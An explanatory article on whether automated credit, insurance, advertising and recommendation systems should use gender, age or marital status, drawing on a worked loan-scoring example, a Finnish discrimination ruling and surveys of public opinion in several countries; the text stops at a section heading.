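# Public objections to the use of gender, age and marital status in automated decisions

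## What does it mean for an automated decision to use gender, age or marital status?

In automated decision-making, a computer system uses data about a person to decide how an organisation will treat them. Banks approve and refuse loans this way, insurers set premiums, and websites choose which products, job advertisements or news stories a visitor sees. These organisations often know a person's gender, age and marital status, and can often guess them when they do not. People have long disagreed about whether organisations should use this information. In American lending, marital status was a political issue by the early 1970s, decades before lenders adopted machine learning.

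The word "use" can mean several things. A lender can put gender into a formula, estimate it from a first name, rely on another fact that correlates with it, or keep it in a separate file to check whether women get worse terms. A person may object to some of these uses but not others.

### How a credit model reaches a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant is reliable and financially stable, but nobody can measure those qualities directly. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that the people who build a credit model instead use information they can record, such as income, debts and past missed payments. Each piece of information that goes into the model is called a feature. The builders also need a record of the outcome they want to predict, such as whether past borrowers defaulted (failed to repay as agreed) within a set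 period. They then fit a formula to those past cases, choosing the weight on each feature so that the formula's predictions match who defaulted as closely as possible.

The formula predicts a new applicant's chance of default. The lender then has to turn that number into a decision, and the simplest way is to use a cut-off.

Take an invented lender that refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 10%. Its model adds up a score:

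z = −2.0 − 0.02 × (yearly income in thousands of dollars) + 0.5 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 0.2 if the applicant is a man + 0.3 if the applicant is unmarried

A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a probability p. Four people apply for 5,000 dollars. Each earns 40,000 dollars a year and has missed one payment.

| Applicant | Score z | Predicted chance of default | Decision at a 10% cut-off | Break-even interest rate |
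|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married woman | −2.3 | 9.1% | Approve | 15.5% |
| Married man | −2.1 | 10.9% | Refuse | 17.9% |
| Unmarried woman | −2.0 | 11.9% | Refuse | 19.2% |
| Unmarried man | −1.8 | 14.2% | Refuse | 22.4% |

The finances are identical in every row. Changing only the married woman's marital status turns her approval into a refusal, and so does changing only her gender. The unmarried woman would need to earn about $50,000 to get the loan that the married woman gets on $40,000.

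The last column is for a lender that adjusts the interest rate instead of refusing applicants. It assumes a one-year loan, funds that cost the lender 5%, and defaulters who repay nothing, so the rate r must satisfy (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05. On a loan of 5,000 dollars, the unmarried woman pays about 184 dollars more than the married one. With a cut-off, the two fields change the decision only for applicants near it. If all four earned 80,000 dollars, the lender would approve them all. Risk-based rates are higher for everyone in the less favoured group, including safe borrowers.

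The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi refused a loan in much this way in July 2015. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes the applicant as a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a thinly populated rural area, who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no payment defaults on record. A scoring service gave him points for his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave fewer points to groups in which poor credit records were more common. Men default more often than women, so men got fewer points. Svea Ekonomi did not look into his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

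Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the lender had discriminated on several grounds at once. It banned the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the ban. Kirsi Pimiä, the ombudsman who had brought the case, said it shows that "anybody can be discriminated against", in remarks published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

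In the invented model, income and missed payments mostly determine the score, and gender and marital status change the decision only in a close case. The Finnish score depended almost entirely on group averages, because the lender knew so little else about the man. That difference matters for what people might object to. The ombudsman's office took the view that statistics about groups must not outweigh facts about the individual, which is a narrower demand than excluding gender altogether.

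### How a recommender ranks what a person sees

A recommender system ranks items such as films, products, advertisements and posts using a user profile, the stored record of what the operator knows about someone. *Discovering the Impact of Knowledge in Recommender Systems* (Amini, Ibrahim and Othman, 2011) describes the basic designs, which later systems have elaborated considerably. A content-based recommender compares new items with those the person has already viewed or rated. A collaborative recommender treats each user's ratings as a row of numbers, finds the handful of users whose rows are most similar to the person's, and recommends things those users liked that the person has not yet seen.

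Unlike those two designs, a demographic recommender needs details such as users' gender and age. It groups users by these features and recommends what others in the group prefer. Its advantage is that it works for new users with no history. Amini and colleagues reported that demographic recommenders were less accurate than methods based on behaviour, that few systems used them, and that websites tended to have poor demographic data.

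Suppose a job site predicts from a woman's past clicks that she has a 5% chance of opening an advertisement for an engineering job and a 4% chance of opening one for an office job, so it lists the engineering job first. The site then adds gender to its model. Her predicted chance of opening the engineering advertisement drops to 3% because few women have clicked on engineering jobs before, and the office job is now listed first. She hasn't been refused anything, and she will probably never learn that a man with the same clicks saw a different list, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan at least knows about the refusal.

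Personalisation means changing what a person is shown or offered according to data about them. The prediction behind it is an example of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. A credit score is another example. The Finnish case also involved data protection law. According to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, Finland's data protection ombudsman classed the lender's online service as automated decision-making under the EU's data protection regulation. The ombudsman ordered the company to tell the complainant what logic it used.

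### Four ways an attribute can be present

Gender, age and marital status are protected attributes in many settings, which means the law restricts unequal treatment based on them. American lending law, for example, protects marital status. An attribute that a lender may not act on can still be lawful to use in a different setting.

An automated decision uses gender, age or marital status most plainly when the applicant supplies the attribute and the model takes it as an input, as in the invented loan example. This is an aware model. If the lender deletes the gender and marital status fields and refits the formula on income and missed payments alone, it has a blind model.

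An inferred attribute is one that a system estimates from other data. A shop might guess from a first name and a series of purchases that a customer is a newly married woman of about thirty, and rank its offers accordingly. The customer never told the shop any of this, and the guess may be wrong.

A proxy is a feature that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. Part-time work is a proxy for gender, since more women than men work part-time. A decision can use this proxy without anyone estimating gender. Kumar and colleagues give the best-known American example, the use of postal codes to deny credit to Black neighbourhoods. They also show how hard it is to say which proxies are objectionable. A broad definition covers any feature statistically linked to a protected attribute, which would include income. A narrower definition covers only features that predict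 default *because* of that link.

In 2007 the US Federal Reserve applied a test of the narrower kind, checking whether a feature still predicts default within a single demographic group. If part-time work predicts default among women alone and among men alone, it gives the lender information beyond gender. If the pattern disappears within each group, part-time work was only standing in for gender. But several features together can also stand in for a demographic trait. Kumar and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Talia Gillis in which the variables in mortgage records, taken together, predicted race better than postal code did.

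Finally, an organisation can hold the attribute only to check results for bias. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that American rules generally barred lenders from asking about an applicant's sex, except for voluntary questions used in self-testing. Few lenders used this exception. For mortgages, a separate law required lenders to collect and report gender and race. Where such records were missing, the federal regulator sometimes estimated borrowers' race from surname and address to check for discrimination. An attribute held only for checking can therefore also be inferred.

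People's objections differ in the same ways. An unmarried woman who resents paying 184 dollars extra may gladly state her marital status for an audit of whether the lender overcharges people like her. A man who readily gives his age on a loan form may dislike a shop inferring it from his browsing. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge a person by a group average has reason to reject the use of gender, whether supplied or inferred, but may accept the use of part-time work if it is relevant to repayment. Someone concerned that fewer women get loans may object to part-time work as a proxy as much as to gender itself. And someone who wants companies to know less will not be reassured that the data are kept in a separate file. All of these people could answer "no" to the question "should lenders use gender?" for different reasons.

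### Treatment, impact and two kinds of fairness

Lawyers draw a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in European law) means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as the invented lender does when it refuses the unmarried woman and approves the married one. Disparate impact (indirect discrimination) occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A lender's rule of accepting only full-time workers would be an example if it excluded more women than men and did little to predict repayment.

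Kumar and colleagues explain that the argument in an American disparate-impact case against a lender has up to three steps. The person suing identifies a specific policy with a disproportionate effect. The lender may answer that the business needs the policy, and the person suing may then reply that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

Whether this second kind of claim is available in American lending is now in dispute. In 2022 Kumar and colleagues reported a general consensus that it was. But according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's web page for its lending regulation, the bureau issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" and stated that the governing Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and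 a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October over the change.

Researchers distinguish procedural fairness from outcome fairness. Procedural fairness concerns how an organisation makes a decision, including which features it uses. "My marriage is none of the bank's business" is a procedural complaint. Outcome fairness concerns how decisions and errors fall on different people and groups. Someone might complain, for example, that a bank wrongly rejects reliable women more often than reliable men.

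Applying the same rule to everyone can still produce different outcomes for different groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, modelled diabetes risk with survey data on 18,000 American adults. Screening every patient with an estimated risk above 1.5% meant screening 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients. Equal screening rates would have required different cut-offs for different groups, so that some patients with the same risk were treated differently. Outcome fairness can also be defined in different ways, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates.

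### Marital status in lending before 1974

American lenders once openly used marital status in their decisions. Kumar and colleagues report that witnesses told Congress lenders had required single women seeking a mortgage to find a male co-signer, a man who promised to repay if the borrower did not. Kiplinger's *50 Years Ago, Women Won Equal Access to Credit* quotes a similar account of credit cards, in which many banks made single, divorced and widowed women bring a man to co-sign, and some counted as little as half of a woman's wages when setting her limit.

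Married women also had trouble getting credit. *A Fresh Look At The Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Reizenstein, 1981) summarises the 1972 findings of the National Commission on Consumer Finance. Creditors generally made a woman reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name, but did not require this of men. They were reluctant to give a married woman credit in her own name or to count her income in a joint application. If the marriage ended, she had trouble re-establishing credit, and a separated woman might find that the accounts were still in her husband's name. In these practices, marital status counted differently for women and men, whereas in the invented model it is a yes-or-no field with the same weight for everyone.

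This rested on an assumption that women would marry, have children, stop work and then fail to pay. Reizenstein writes that some creditors asked about birth control, and some demanded a sworn statement that the applicant would not endanger repayment by having children. Others worried about state property laws that limited, or seemed to limit, a wife's ability to take on debt. Congress responded with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which at first covered only sex and marital status. That December, the Kansas Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights finished a six-month study of card issuers in three cities and found that creditworthy married, divorced and widowed women still had more difficulty getting credit than comparable men.

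The statistics of the time did not support the lenders. Reizenstein cites a 1964 study in which 176 of 8,795 accounts held by single men went into default, or 2%, against 33 of 4,337 held by single women, or about 0.75%. The comparison probably makes women look somewhat safer than they were, because lenders had held them to a higher standard and the accounts they did open may have been unusually safe. Still, a model fitted to those accounts, with gender as an input, would have given single women the better score. Half a century later, the Finnish scoring service favoured women for the same reason, and the lender that relied on it still lost before the tribunal. Correcting a false belief about women would have met only part of the complaint of the 1970s, which was also that creditors judged applicants as members of a class and not as individuals. That objection applies equally to the man in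 rural Finland, though the averages used against him may have been accurate.

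## Which personal attributes do people think lenders and insurers may use?

Pollsters and researchers have asked people which facts about a customer a company may fairly use. Most of these surveys concern insurance. Using gender gets low approval in nearly all of them. Fewer surveys cover age or marital status, and evidence on lending is especially scarce.

### An American survey of lending and car insurance

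The fullest survey, reported in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021), covers both lenders and insurers. The polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults in February 2019. Each person read two scenarios in random order. In one, a car insurer planned to predict which customers would file a claim, and to charge those people more or refuse to cover them. In the other, a lender planned to predict who would fail to repay on time, and to charge those people more interest or refuse them a loan.

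Kiviat listed 16 types of data for each company. Respondents read that the company had done a statistical analysis and said every type on its list helped with the prediction. They then rated each type on a five-point scale: very unfair (1), somewhat unfair (2), neither fair nor unfair (3), somewhat fair (4) or very fair (5). Ten types appeared on both lists. The table gives average ratings for eight of them and for rent payments, which were only on the lender's list.

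| Type of data | Lending | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the rent on time | 3.97 | – |
| Credit report or score | 3.82 | 2.76 |
| Income | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.75 | 3.98 |
| Zip code | 2.37 | 2.58 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | 1.70 |
| Sex/gender | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Websites visited | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Race/ethnicity | 1.86 | 1.77 |

On average, respondents thought it "somewhat unfair" for a lender or a car insurer to use gender. In lending, the ratings for gender, race, web browsing and grocery purchases were so close that their order could be due to chance. In car insurance, respondents rated gender slightly fairer to use than web browsing or grocery purchases, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

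These results suggest that people don't object to the use of gender mainly because nobody chooses it. Respondents disliked companies using their grocery purchases and the websites they visit at least as much, even though people choose both, so data about a person's behaviour isn't necessarily acceptable. Whether someone pays the rent on time is also more or less a choice, and respondents found it the most acceptable thing for a lender to look at.

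Respondents' views on some data depended heavily on the type of company. Speeding tickets were considered fair for car insurers to use by 75% of respondents, but only 33% thought so for lenders. Credit reports and scores showed the reverse pattern, with 68% calling their use fair for lenders and 36% for car insurers. The average ratings for income, credit scores and speeding tickets each differed by more than a point between the two types of company. The average for gender differed by only 0.09 points, even though American car insurers widely used sex to set prices at the time and the law barred lenders from considering it.

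Kiviat thinks that telling people the data were predictive probably made them more lenient. If so, the low rating for gender understates the objection. But respondents were not told who would gain or lose, and some might have answered differently if they had read that women would get cheaper or more expensive loans.

### Relevance and mixed groups

For some types of data, Kiviat reminded people of their rating and asked them to explain it. Those who had rated a use as fair mostly answered that the data were related to what the company wanted to predict. A few relied on the statistical link they had read about, but far more gave a reason why the link made sense. Some compared similar situations, reasoning that a person who doesn't pay the television bill on time may not pay a loan on time either. Others took the data as a sign of character. One respondent expected people who were responsible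 with credit to be responsible drivers. Kiviat points out that arguments from character apply more widely, because a supposedly reckless person can be reckless about anything. Somebody can therefore justify using speeding tickets to judge a borrower.

Those who had rated a use as unfair sometimes denied any connection. More often, they complained that the company would lump together people who were morally different. Many made this point about the number of addresses a person had lived at in five years. One person moves because of an eviction and another for a better job, but the lender sees the same number for both. They said much the same about insurers tracking the time of day people drive. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one wrote. Some respondents also wanted to know whether the person had been in control of events, since medical bills can damage a credit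 score and a sharp rent increase can force someone to move.

Respondents objected to only some uses of group averages. Half thought it fair for an insurer to track hard braking and sharp turns, and few of them worried in their explanations about drivers who brake hard to avoid an accident. Only about 30% thought it fair to track when or where a person drives. Kiviat concludes that people accept being grouped with others if the group seems morally uniform. Moving can suggest either instability or success, and 36% of respondents thought it fair for lenders to use a person's number of addresses, while 37% thought it unfair.

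Kiviat quotes answers about house moves, bills, credit and driving, so applying these explanations to gender is an extrapolation, though it seems a small one. Men include many careful and many careless borrowers, and it is hard to say why being a man would make anyone miss a payment. The category "unmarried" also covers very different people, such as students, widows and people who left violent spouses. It is harder to guess what people think about the use of age, because older drivers usually have more experience and the link to accidents is easy to see. Kiviat's survey did not include questions about age or marital status, so it cannot show what people think about the use of either.

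### Age and marital status in insurance

The Consumer Federation of America's *According to National Survey, Consumers Disapprove of Factors that Auto Insurers Use* (2012) reports interviews with 1,010 American adults in June 2012 about eleven factors in car insurance prices. Two thirds (66%) thought it very or somewhat fair to use age. Only 30% thought so about gender, the lowest figure of the eleven, and 74% thought so about the number of years a driver had held a licence, which is partly a measure of age.

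The federation did not ask about marital status, although its price comparison showed that it can greatly affect quotes. The insurer Geico quoted a single bank teller in Louisville $1,828 a year for minimum cover. When the federation changed only her marital status, the quote fell to $800. State Farm, another large insurer, quoted her $1,352 in both cases.

The Insurance Research Council, which insurance companies support, surveyed 1,500 American adults online in May 2023 about 14 factors in car insurance. *IRC Survey Finds Support for the Use of Insurance Rating Factors* reports that 41% called the use of marital status fair, the lowest share for any factor. The shares were 42% for gender and 45% for education, and a majority accepted each of the other eleven factors. The council's public summaries do not list all 14, but if age was one of them, most respondents accepted it.

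The two gender figures, 30% in 2012 and 42% in 2023, do not reliably show a change in public opinion. The federation campaigns against insurers' use of factors unrelated to driving, while the council's backers use those factors. The surveys' methods also differed. The Insurance Research Council's *Public Perceptions Regarding the Fairness of Insurance Rating Factors*, a summary of the 2023 survey, reports "fair" and "not fair" shares that add up to 100% after the council removed the "don't know" answers, so it has no category for people who find a factor neither fair nor unfair, an option that Kiviat offered.

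Survey answers about driving data from tracking devices show how much such details can matter. The council found that 75% of respondents considered insurers' use of this data fair, whereas Kiviat's figures ranged from about 30% to 50% depending on what the device recorded. The ranking of the factors varied less than the percentages. In all three American surveys, people were happiest with insurers using a driver's record and much less happy with them using gender.

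European surveys show a similar dislike of gender pricing. Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner (2014), in *Unisex Insurance Pricing*, surveyed consumers in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland about motor, annuity, term life and health insurance. Gender was one of the pricing factors respondents accepted least, but they considered it far less discriminatory than the European Court of Justice did in its 2011 ruling, which ended gender-based premiums in the EU. Störmer (2014), in *Optimizing insurance pricing by incorporating consumers' perceptions of risk classification*, analysed more than 1,500 questionnaires from the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Respondents largely approved of the usual factors in motor and term life insurance, provided they could understand how the insurer used them.

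### A Dutch test of logic and control

*Discrimination and AI in Insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey, which asked about both gender and age and measured two possible reasons for people's views. The sample of 999 Dutch adults, drawn from an online panel, was varied but not fully representative. Respondents read one-sentence examples, such as an insurer basing a car premium on the customer's postal code. They rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) whether they agreed that the practice was fair, that it was logical and that it let the policyholder influence the premium. All the examples in the table are about car insurance except the step counter, where life insurance customers got a discount for walking more than 10,000 steps a day.

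| Basis for the premium | Customer can influence it | Logical | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker that records driving | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| Price of the car | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| Age | 2.35 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| Postal code | 2.16 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| Step counter | 2.81 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| Gender | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.73 |

Only the driving tracker and the price of the car scored above the midpoint for fairness. (The article's text names the car's top speed instead of its price, but top speed averaged 2.30, which is below the midpoint.) Age scored slightly below the midpoint, while gender scored near the colour of the car, at 1.62. The least popular basis was whether the customer's house number was odd or even. Some Dutch insurers had used house numbers in a similar way, charging different premiums for those with a letter in them, such as 10A.

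Respondents thought people had more influence over their step count than over their age, yet they rated age as fairer to use. Perceived logic may explain this, since they also found age much more logical. The gap between age and gender fits the same explanation. People can do little about either, and the two differ far more on logic than on influence. Across respondents, ratings of logic accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness ratings, while ratings of influence accounted for 54%. This is close to what Kiviat found in the free-text answers.

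These results call for caution because the same people rated each practice as logical and as fair within minutes, so some may have given the same gut reaction twice. The introduction to the car insurance questions also mentioned age as something the insurer already used, which may have made it seem normal. But it mentioned the customer's address too, and that did little to make the use of postal codes seem acceptable. Gender-based premiums had been illegal in the Netherlands for more than a decade, so respondents may have found them strange partly because they had not seen them in years.

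Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also described a life insurer that charged more in poorer neighbourhoods because poorer people die younger on average. Respondents rated this 2.19 for fairness. The rating fell slightly, to 1.99, when the researchers added that people with a migration background would pay more on average as a result, although the practice itself was the same. Respondents disliked insurance only for family doctors (1.85) about as much as insurance only for the unemployed (1.88), so they were not simply siding with disadvantaged groups.

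### Age and marital status in lending

A brief search found no representative survey, in any country, that asked whether lenders may use an applicant's age or marital status. The only figure it found for marital status was the insurance industry's 41%, which concerns car insurance. The insurance results for age are a poor guide to lending, because the obvious reason to accept the use of age in insurance is that age is related to driving. Kiviat's respondents judged the use of speeding tickets differently for lenders than for insurers, and they might well do the same with age.

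In a handful of studies, people looked closely at AI credit decisions. In *I think this is fair* (2025), one participant objected to age as irrelevant, saying lenders should not discriminate by it and should ask only whether applicants "can pay back the loan". A participant in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) expected the AI to base its decision on savings and salary and to ignore gender. Another would let the lender give the model an applicant's gender, as long as it did not affect the decision.

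In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), members of the public reviewed the decisions of a loan model with 49 features, including gender, age and marital status. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change the weight the model gave to a feature. This differs from saying whether a lender may use marital status at all. Someone might call a decision fair because the applicant could not afford the loan, whatever they thought of the model's other features.

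Professionals disagree about age too. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) reports workshops in which loan officers and data scientists both considered it unfair for an AI system to use gender or citizenship, but age was more contentious. Loan officers pointed out that young applicants often cannot show a long credit history, which puts them at a disadvantage even if the lender does not consider age directly. Respondents in Kiviat's survey rated credit scores highly, but if a score rewards a long history, people who approve of it may not realise that it disadvantages the young.

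### A British experiment with real payments

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* describes an experiment in which participants' judgements, unlike survey ratings, could change what other people earned. The team, which runs behavioural experiments for governments, carried it out in August and September 2019 with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British body set up to advise on data-driven technology.

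Some participants played bank executives and chose between two banks. Executives received £5 for choosing Bank A, which judged loan applicants on financial information such as salary, employment and debts. They received £6.50 for choosing Bank B, which used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information. Another 1,828 participants, called spectators, each saw a pair of executives who had made opposite choices. Spectators could move money from one executive to the other in 25p steps, at no cost to themselves, and the team promised to carry out one in five of their decisions.

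Moving 75p to the executive who had chosen Bank A gave both executives the same pay, so a spectator might do that simply because they prefer equality. Moving more than 75p left Bank B's executive with less than the other, which looks more like a penalty. The team randomly varied what spectators read about Bank B.

| Description of Bank B | Average moved to Bank A's executive | Spectators who moved more than 75p |
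|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% |
| Data such as salary and occupation may lead to different credit for men and women | 62p | 31.8% |
| Data such as salary, postcode and occupation may lead to different credit for different ethnicities | 63p | 33.5% |
| Social media data may lead to different credit for people with a larger or smaller social media presence | 76p | 33.8% |

After adjustment for spectators' age, income and other characteristics, the gender description increased the average transfer by 35p (95% confidence interval roughly 14p to 55p). The increases for ethnicity and social media were 36p and 45p, and the differences between the three could be due to chance. For comparison, the team asked spectators to imagine that Bank B avoided British tax through the Cayman Islands. Those who had read the neutral description said they would then move 155p, which was 127p more than before.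 The three descriptions therefore had 27% to 36% of the effect of tax avoidance, although the tax question was hypothetical and people may be harsher when no money is at stake.

The Behavioural Insights Team also checked whether people penalised Bank B more when their own group stood to lose. Women moved somewhat more money than men in response to the gender description, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

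The experiment is about proxies for gender, and about an outcome that spectators could easily picture. None of the descriptions has the bank using gender itself. Salary was one of the two proxies, and Bank A used it too, so it might also have offered men and women different credit, but spectators read that warning only about Bank B. Kiviat's American respondents, who saw income as a plain item on a list, rated it 3.58 out of 5 for lending. People who accept a feature when they see it named may object to it once they learn whom it could affect.

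The team then asked spectators to suppose that Bank B predicted applicants' reliability more accurately than Bank A. Spectators who had read the neutral description now transferred an average of 4p to Bank B's executive instead of Bank A's. Among those who had read the gender description, the average transfer to Bank A's executive fell only from 62p to 44p.

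## Which personal attributes do people accept in recommendations and advertising?

Few people support lenders and insurers using a customer's gender, but many accept it in advertising. In a 2019 survey, gender and age were the only personal details that majorities in Germany, Great Britain and the United States all accepted for personalised advertising. Most Americans also accepted the use of marital status.

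### A 2019 survey in three countries

*Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online*, by Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, reports survey answers from 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States. The polling company Dalia Research ran the survey online, in Germany in September 2019 and in the other two countries that November. It matched each sample to the population by age, gender and education, but left out anyone over 65. Acceptance generally fell with age, so the survey probably slightly overstates acceptance among all adults.

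The questionnaire in *Artificial Intelligence in Online Environments* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) asked how acceptable it was for online platforms to use each of eleven kinds of information "about you to create personalized advertising". The four answers ran from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable", with no neutral option. For each of seven of these kinds of information, the table shows the share of respondents who found its use somewhat or very acceptable.

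| Information used for personalised advertising | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 74% |
| Age | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Relationship or marital status | 39% | 52% | 62% |
| Personality | 38% | 54% | 68% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 46% | 57% |
| Political views | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| Household income | 23% | 34% | 40% |

Most Germans rejected the use of marital status and most Americans accepted it, while the British figure was within the three-point margin of error of an even split. The survey item combined relationship and marital status, so some respondents may have been thinking of "single" on a social media profile rather than a legal record.

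The researchers describe these answers as views on personalisation, but the question was only about advertising. It did not cover whether a film site may use a viewer's gender to suggest films, for example, and it did not specify whether the platform got the information from the user or guessed it. The introduction to the question also gave gender, age, interests and political views as examples of what such advertising uses, which may have made using them seem normal. Even so, only 29% of Germans accepted the use of political views.

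Whether people accept a company's use of a personal attribute evidently depends on the setting. Only 40% of Americans accepted the use of income in advertising, though Kiviat's respondents had rated it one of the fairest things for a lender to consider. Gender, by contrast, was more accepted in advertising than in lending.

### The acceptability gap

In the same survey, more people accepted personalised services than accepted the use of the data behind them. While 77% of Germans, 84% of Britons and 88% of Americans accepted personalised film and music recommendations, only 37%, 42% and 47% respectively accepted the recording and use of their browsing and search history.

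Kozyreva and colleagues call this difference the acceptability gap. They converted each answer to a number from 0 (not acceptable at all) to 1 (very acceptable), then averaged each person's answers separately for nine services, eleven kinds of personal information, and eight kinds of recorded data such as location history and emails. The median score for personal information was 0.22 lower than the median for services in Germany, 0.17 lower in Great Britain and 0.15 lower in the United States. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents gave services a higher average than both information and recorded data.

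This is good evidence that people can approve of a service without approving of everything its operator collects. It is weaker evidence that people contradict themselves, because the averages cover different things. The list of information included religious views, sexual orientation and personal tragedies, which a site has little need to know when it recommends a restaurant.

Someone can have a gap of 0.15, as large as the American one, and still be entirely happy for advertisers to use her age, gender and marital status. For example, a woman might find all nine services "somewhat acceptable", which scores 0.67 if the four answers are evenly spaced. She might find the use of those three attributes "very acceptable" (1) and the use of the other eight kinds of information "not very acceptable" (0.33). Her average for information would be (3 × 1 + 8 × 0.33) / 11, or about 0.52, which is 0.15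 below her average for services.

The gap disappears for gender and age when their use in advertising is compared with personalised advertising itself. Personalised commercial advertising was acceptable to 51% of Germans, 62% of Britons and 67% of Americans. Using gender to personalise advertising was slightly more acceptable than that in Britain and clearly more acceptable in Germany and the United States. Using age was also more acceptable in all three countries, but by a smaller margin. Using marital status was less acceptable than personalised advertising in all three.

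The researchers suggest two possible explanations for the overall gap. People may value both privacy and convenience and put up with the conflict, or they may not realise how much data the services need. The wording of the questions counts somewhat against the second explanation. Each question about a service was whether websites may "collect and use data about you and your past online activities" to provide it, so respondents had at least read that it used data, though they may still have had little idea which data.

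### Political advertising

Political campaigns also use personal details to choose which voters see a message, which is called microtargeting. *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?* (Bon, Dommett and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys conducted around the 2020 American election and the 2021 Dutch and German elections. The questions on targeting went to 3,956 Americans, 4,920 Germans and 1,264 Dutch people. The table shows how many found it fairly or very acceptable for campaigners to use each kind of information, excluding those who answered "don't know".

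| Information used for political targeting | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Age | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Gender | 57% | 44% | 45% |
| Relationship or marital status | 52% | 45% | 43% |
| Ethnicity | 49% | 38% | 27% |
| Sexual orientation | 39% | 27% | 21% |

The Dutch percentages are less reliable than the others because Dutch respondents rated only the kinds of information they believed campaigns were using. The detailed analysis of gender therefore covers only about 500 Dutch respondents.

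A majority supported the use of age in all three countries, but the use of gender had majority support only in the United States. Bon and colleagues expected people to be more comfortable with facts that are public or visible, such as age, gender and ethnicity, than with traits that a campaign must infer or persuade people to reveal, such as relationship status and political views. They correctly predicted that political views and ethnicity would be exceptions. Support for using gender and relationship status differed by no more than five points in any country, even though the researchers had put them in different groups, so visibility does not explain much about these two attributes. The question also didn't mention how campaigners had got the information, so the answers don't show whether people mind an inferred attribute more than one they supplied.

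The contrast with the 2019 survey is more informative. Among Germans, 29% accepted the use of political views for advertising in general, and 71% accepted it for political advertising. Acceptance of the use of gender fell from 64% for advertising in general to 44% for political advertising. The surveys used different pollsters and wording, and only one left out "don't know" answers, so small differences between them mean little. But these differences in method are unlikely to explain a 42-point rise in one figure and a 20-point fall in another. More likely, voters see why a party would want to know their politics but are less sure why it needs their gender.

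In the American survey, Black respondents were more accepting of the use of gender and ethnicity than White respondents, although one might expect them to worry more about discrimination. After adjustment for age, education, political outlook and other characteristics, their odds of giving a more favourable answer were about 2.2 times as high for gender and about twice as high for ethnicity. Bon and colleagues suggest that minority voters may have found such contact from campaigns helpful, but they did not test this. American men were somewhat more accepting of the use of gender than American women.

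An experiment shows that the message affects how people judge targeting. Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues (2024), in *Citizens' Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, asked 14,390 people in 25 countries to rate descriptions of political advertisements that varied in four ways. People preferred targeting by general characteristics to targeting by detailed individual ones, but their ratings depended more on whether the advertisement came from a party they liked and dealt with an issue they cared about. People may therefore tolerate personalised advertising partly because it shows them things they already want to see.

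### What recommender users call fair

When researchers ask people about fairness in recommendations, the discussion tends to turn to the people whose products are recommended. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), Sonboli, Smith and colleagues interviewed 30 students aged 18 to 32 at an American university. Very few had considered whether a recommender might be unfair to sellers or musicians, but after a short discussion many thought it important. One reasoned that little-known musicians on Spotify start at a disadvantage to those the algorithm already favours.

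The students also wanted to know why they were seeing particular items. Several wanted to choose between a list based only on their tastes and one adjusted to give neglected providers more exposure. One called the adjusted list "manipulative in some sort of way". The interviewers did not ask whether a recommender may use gender or age as a feature, so the students' silence about this doesn't mean they approve.

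Newer studies address related questions but do not answer that one. In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (2026), Khan, Herder and colleagues asked 28 people living in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs. The participants later saw the same songs with labels such as female artist, LGBTQ+ or European, and could revise their rankings. Twenty-four changed nothing. A few disliked the labels themselves, and one wrote, "I typically find it useless to categorize music based on the author's attribute."

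These labels described the songs and artists, whereas a demographic recommender classifies the listeners. The participants also saw the songs in the order they had already chosen, and Khan and colleagues think many stuck with their first decision. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that recorded how people reacted when shown recommendations based on their own gender or age.

### Do gender and age improve recommendations?

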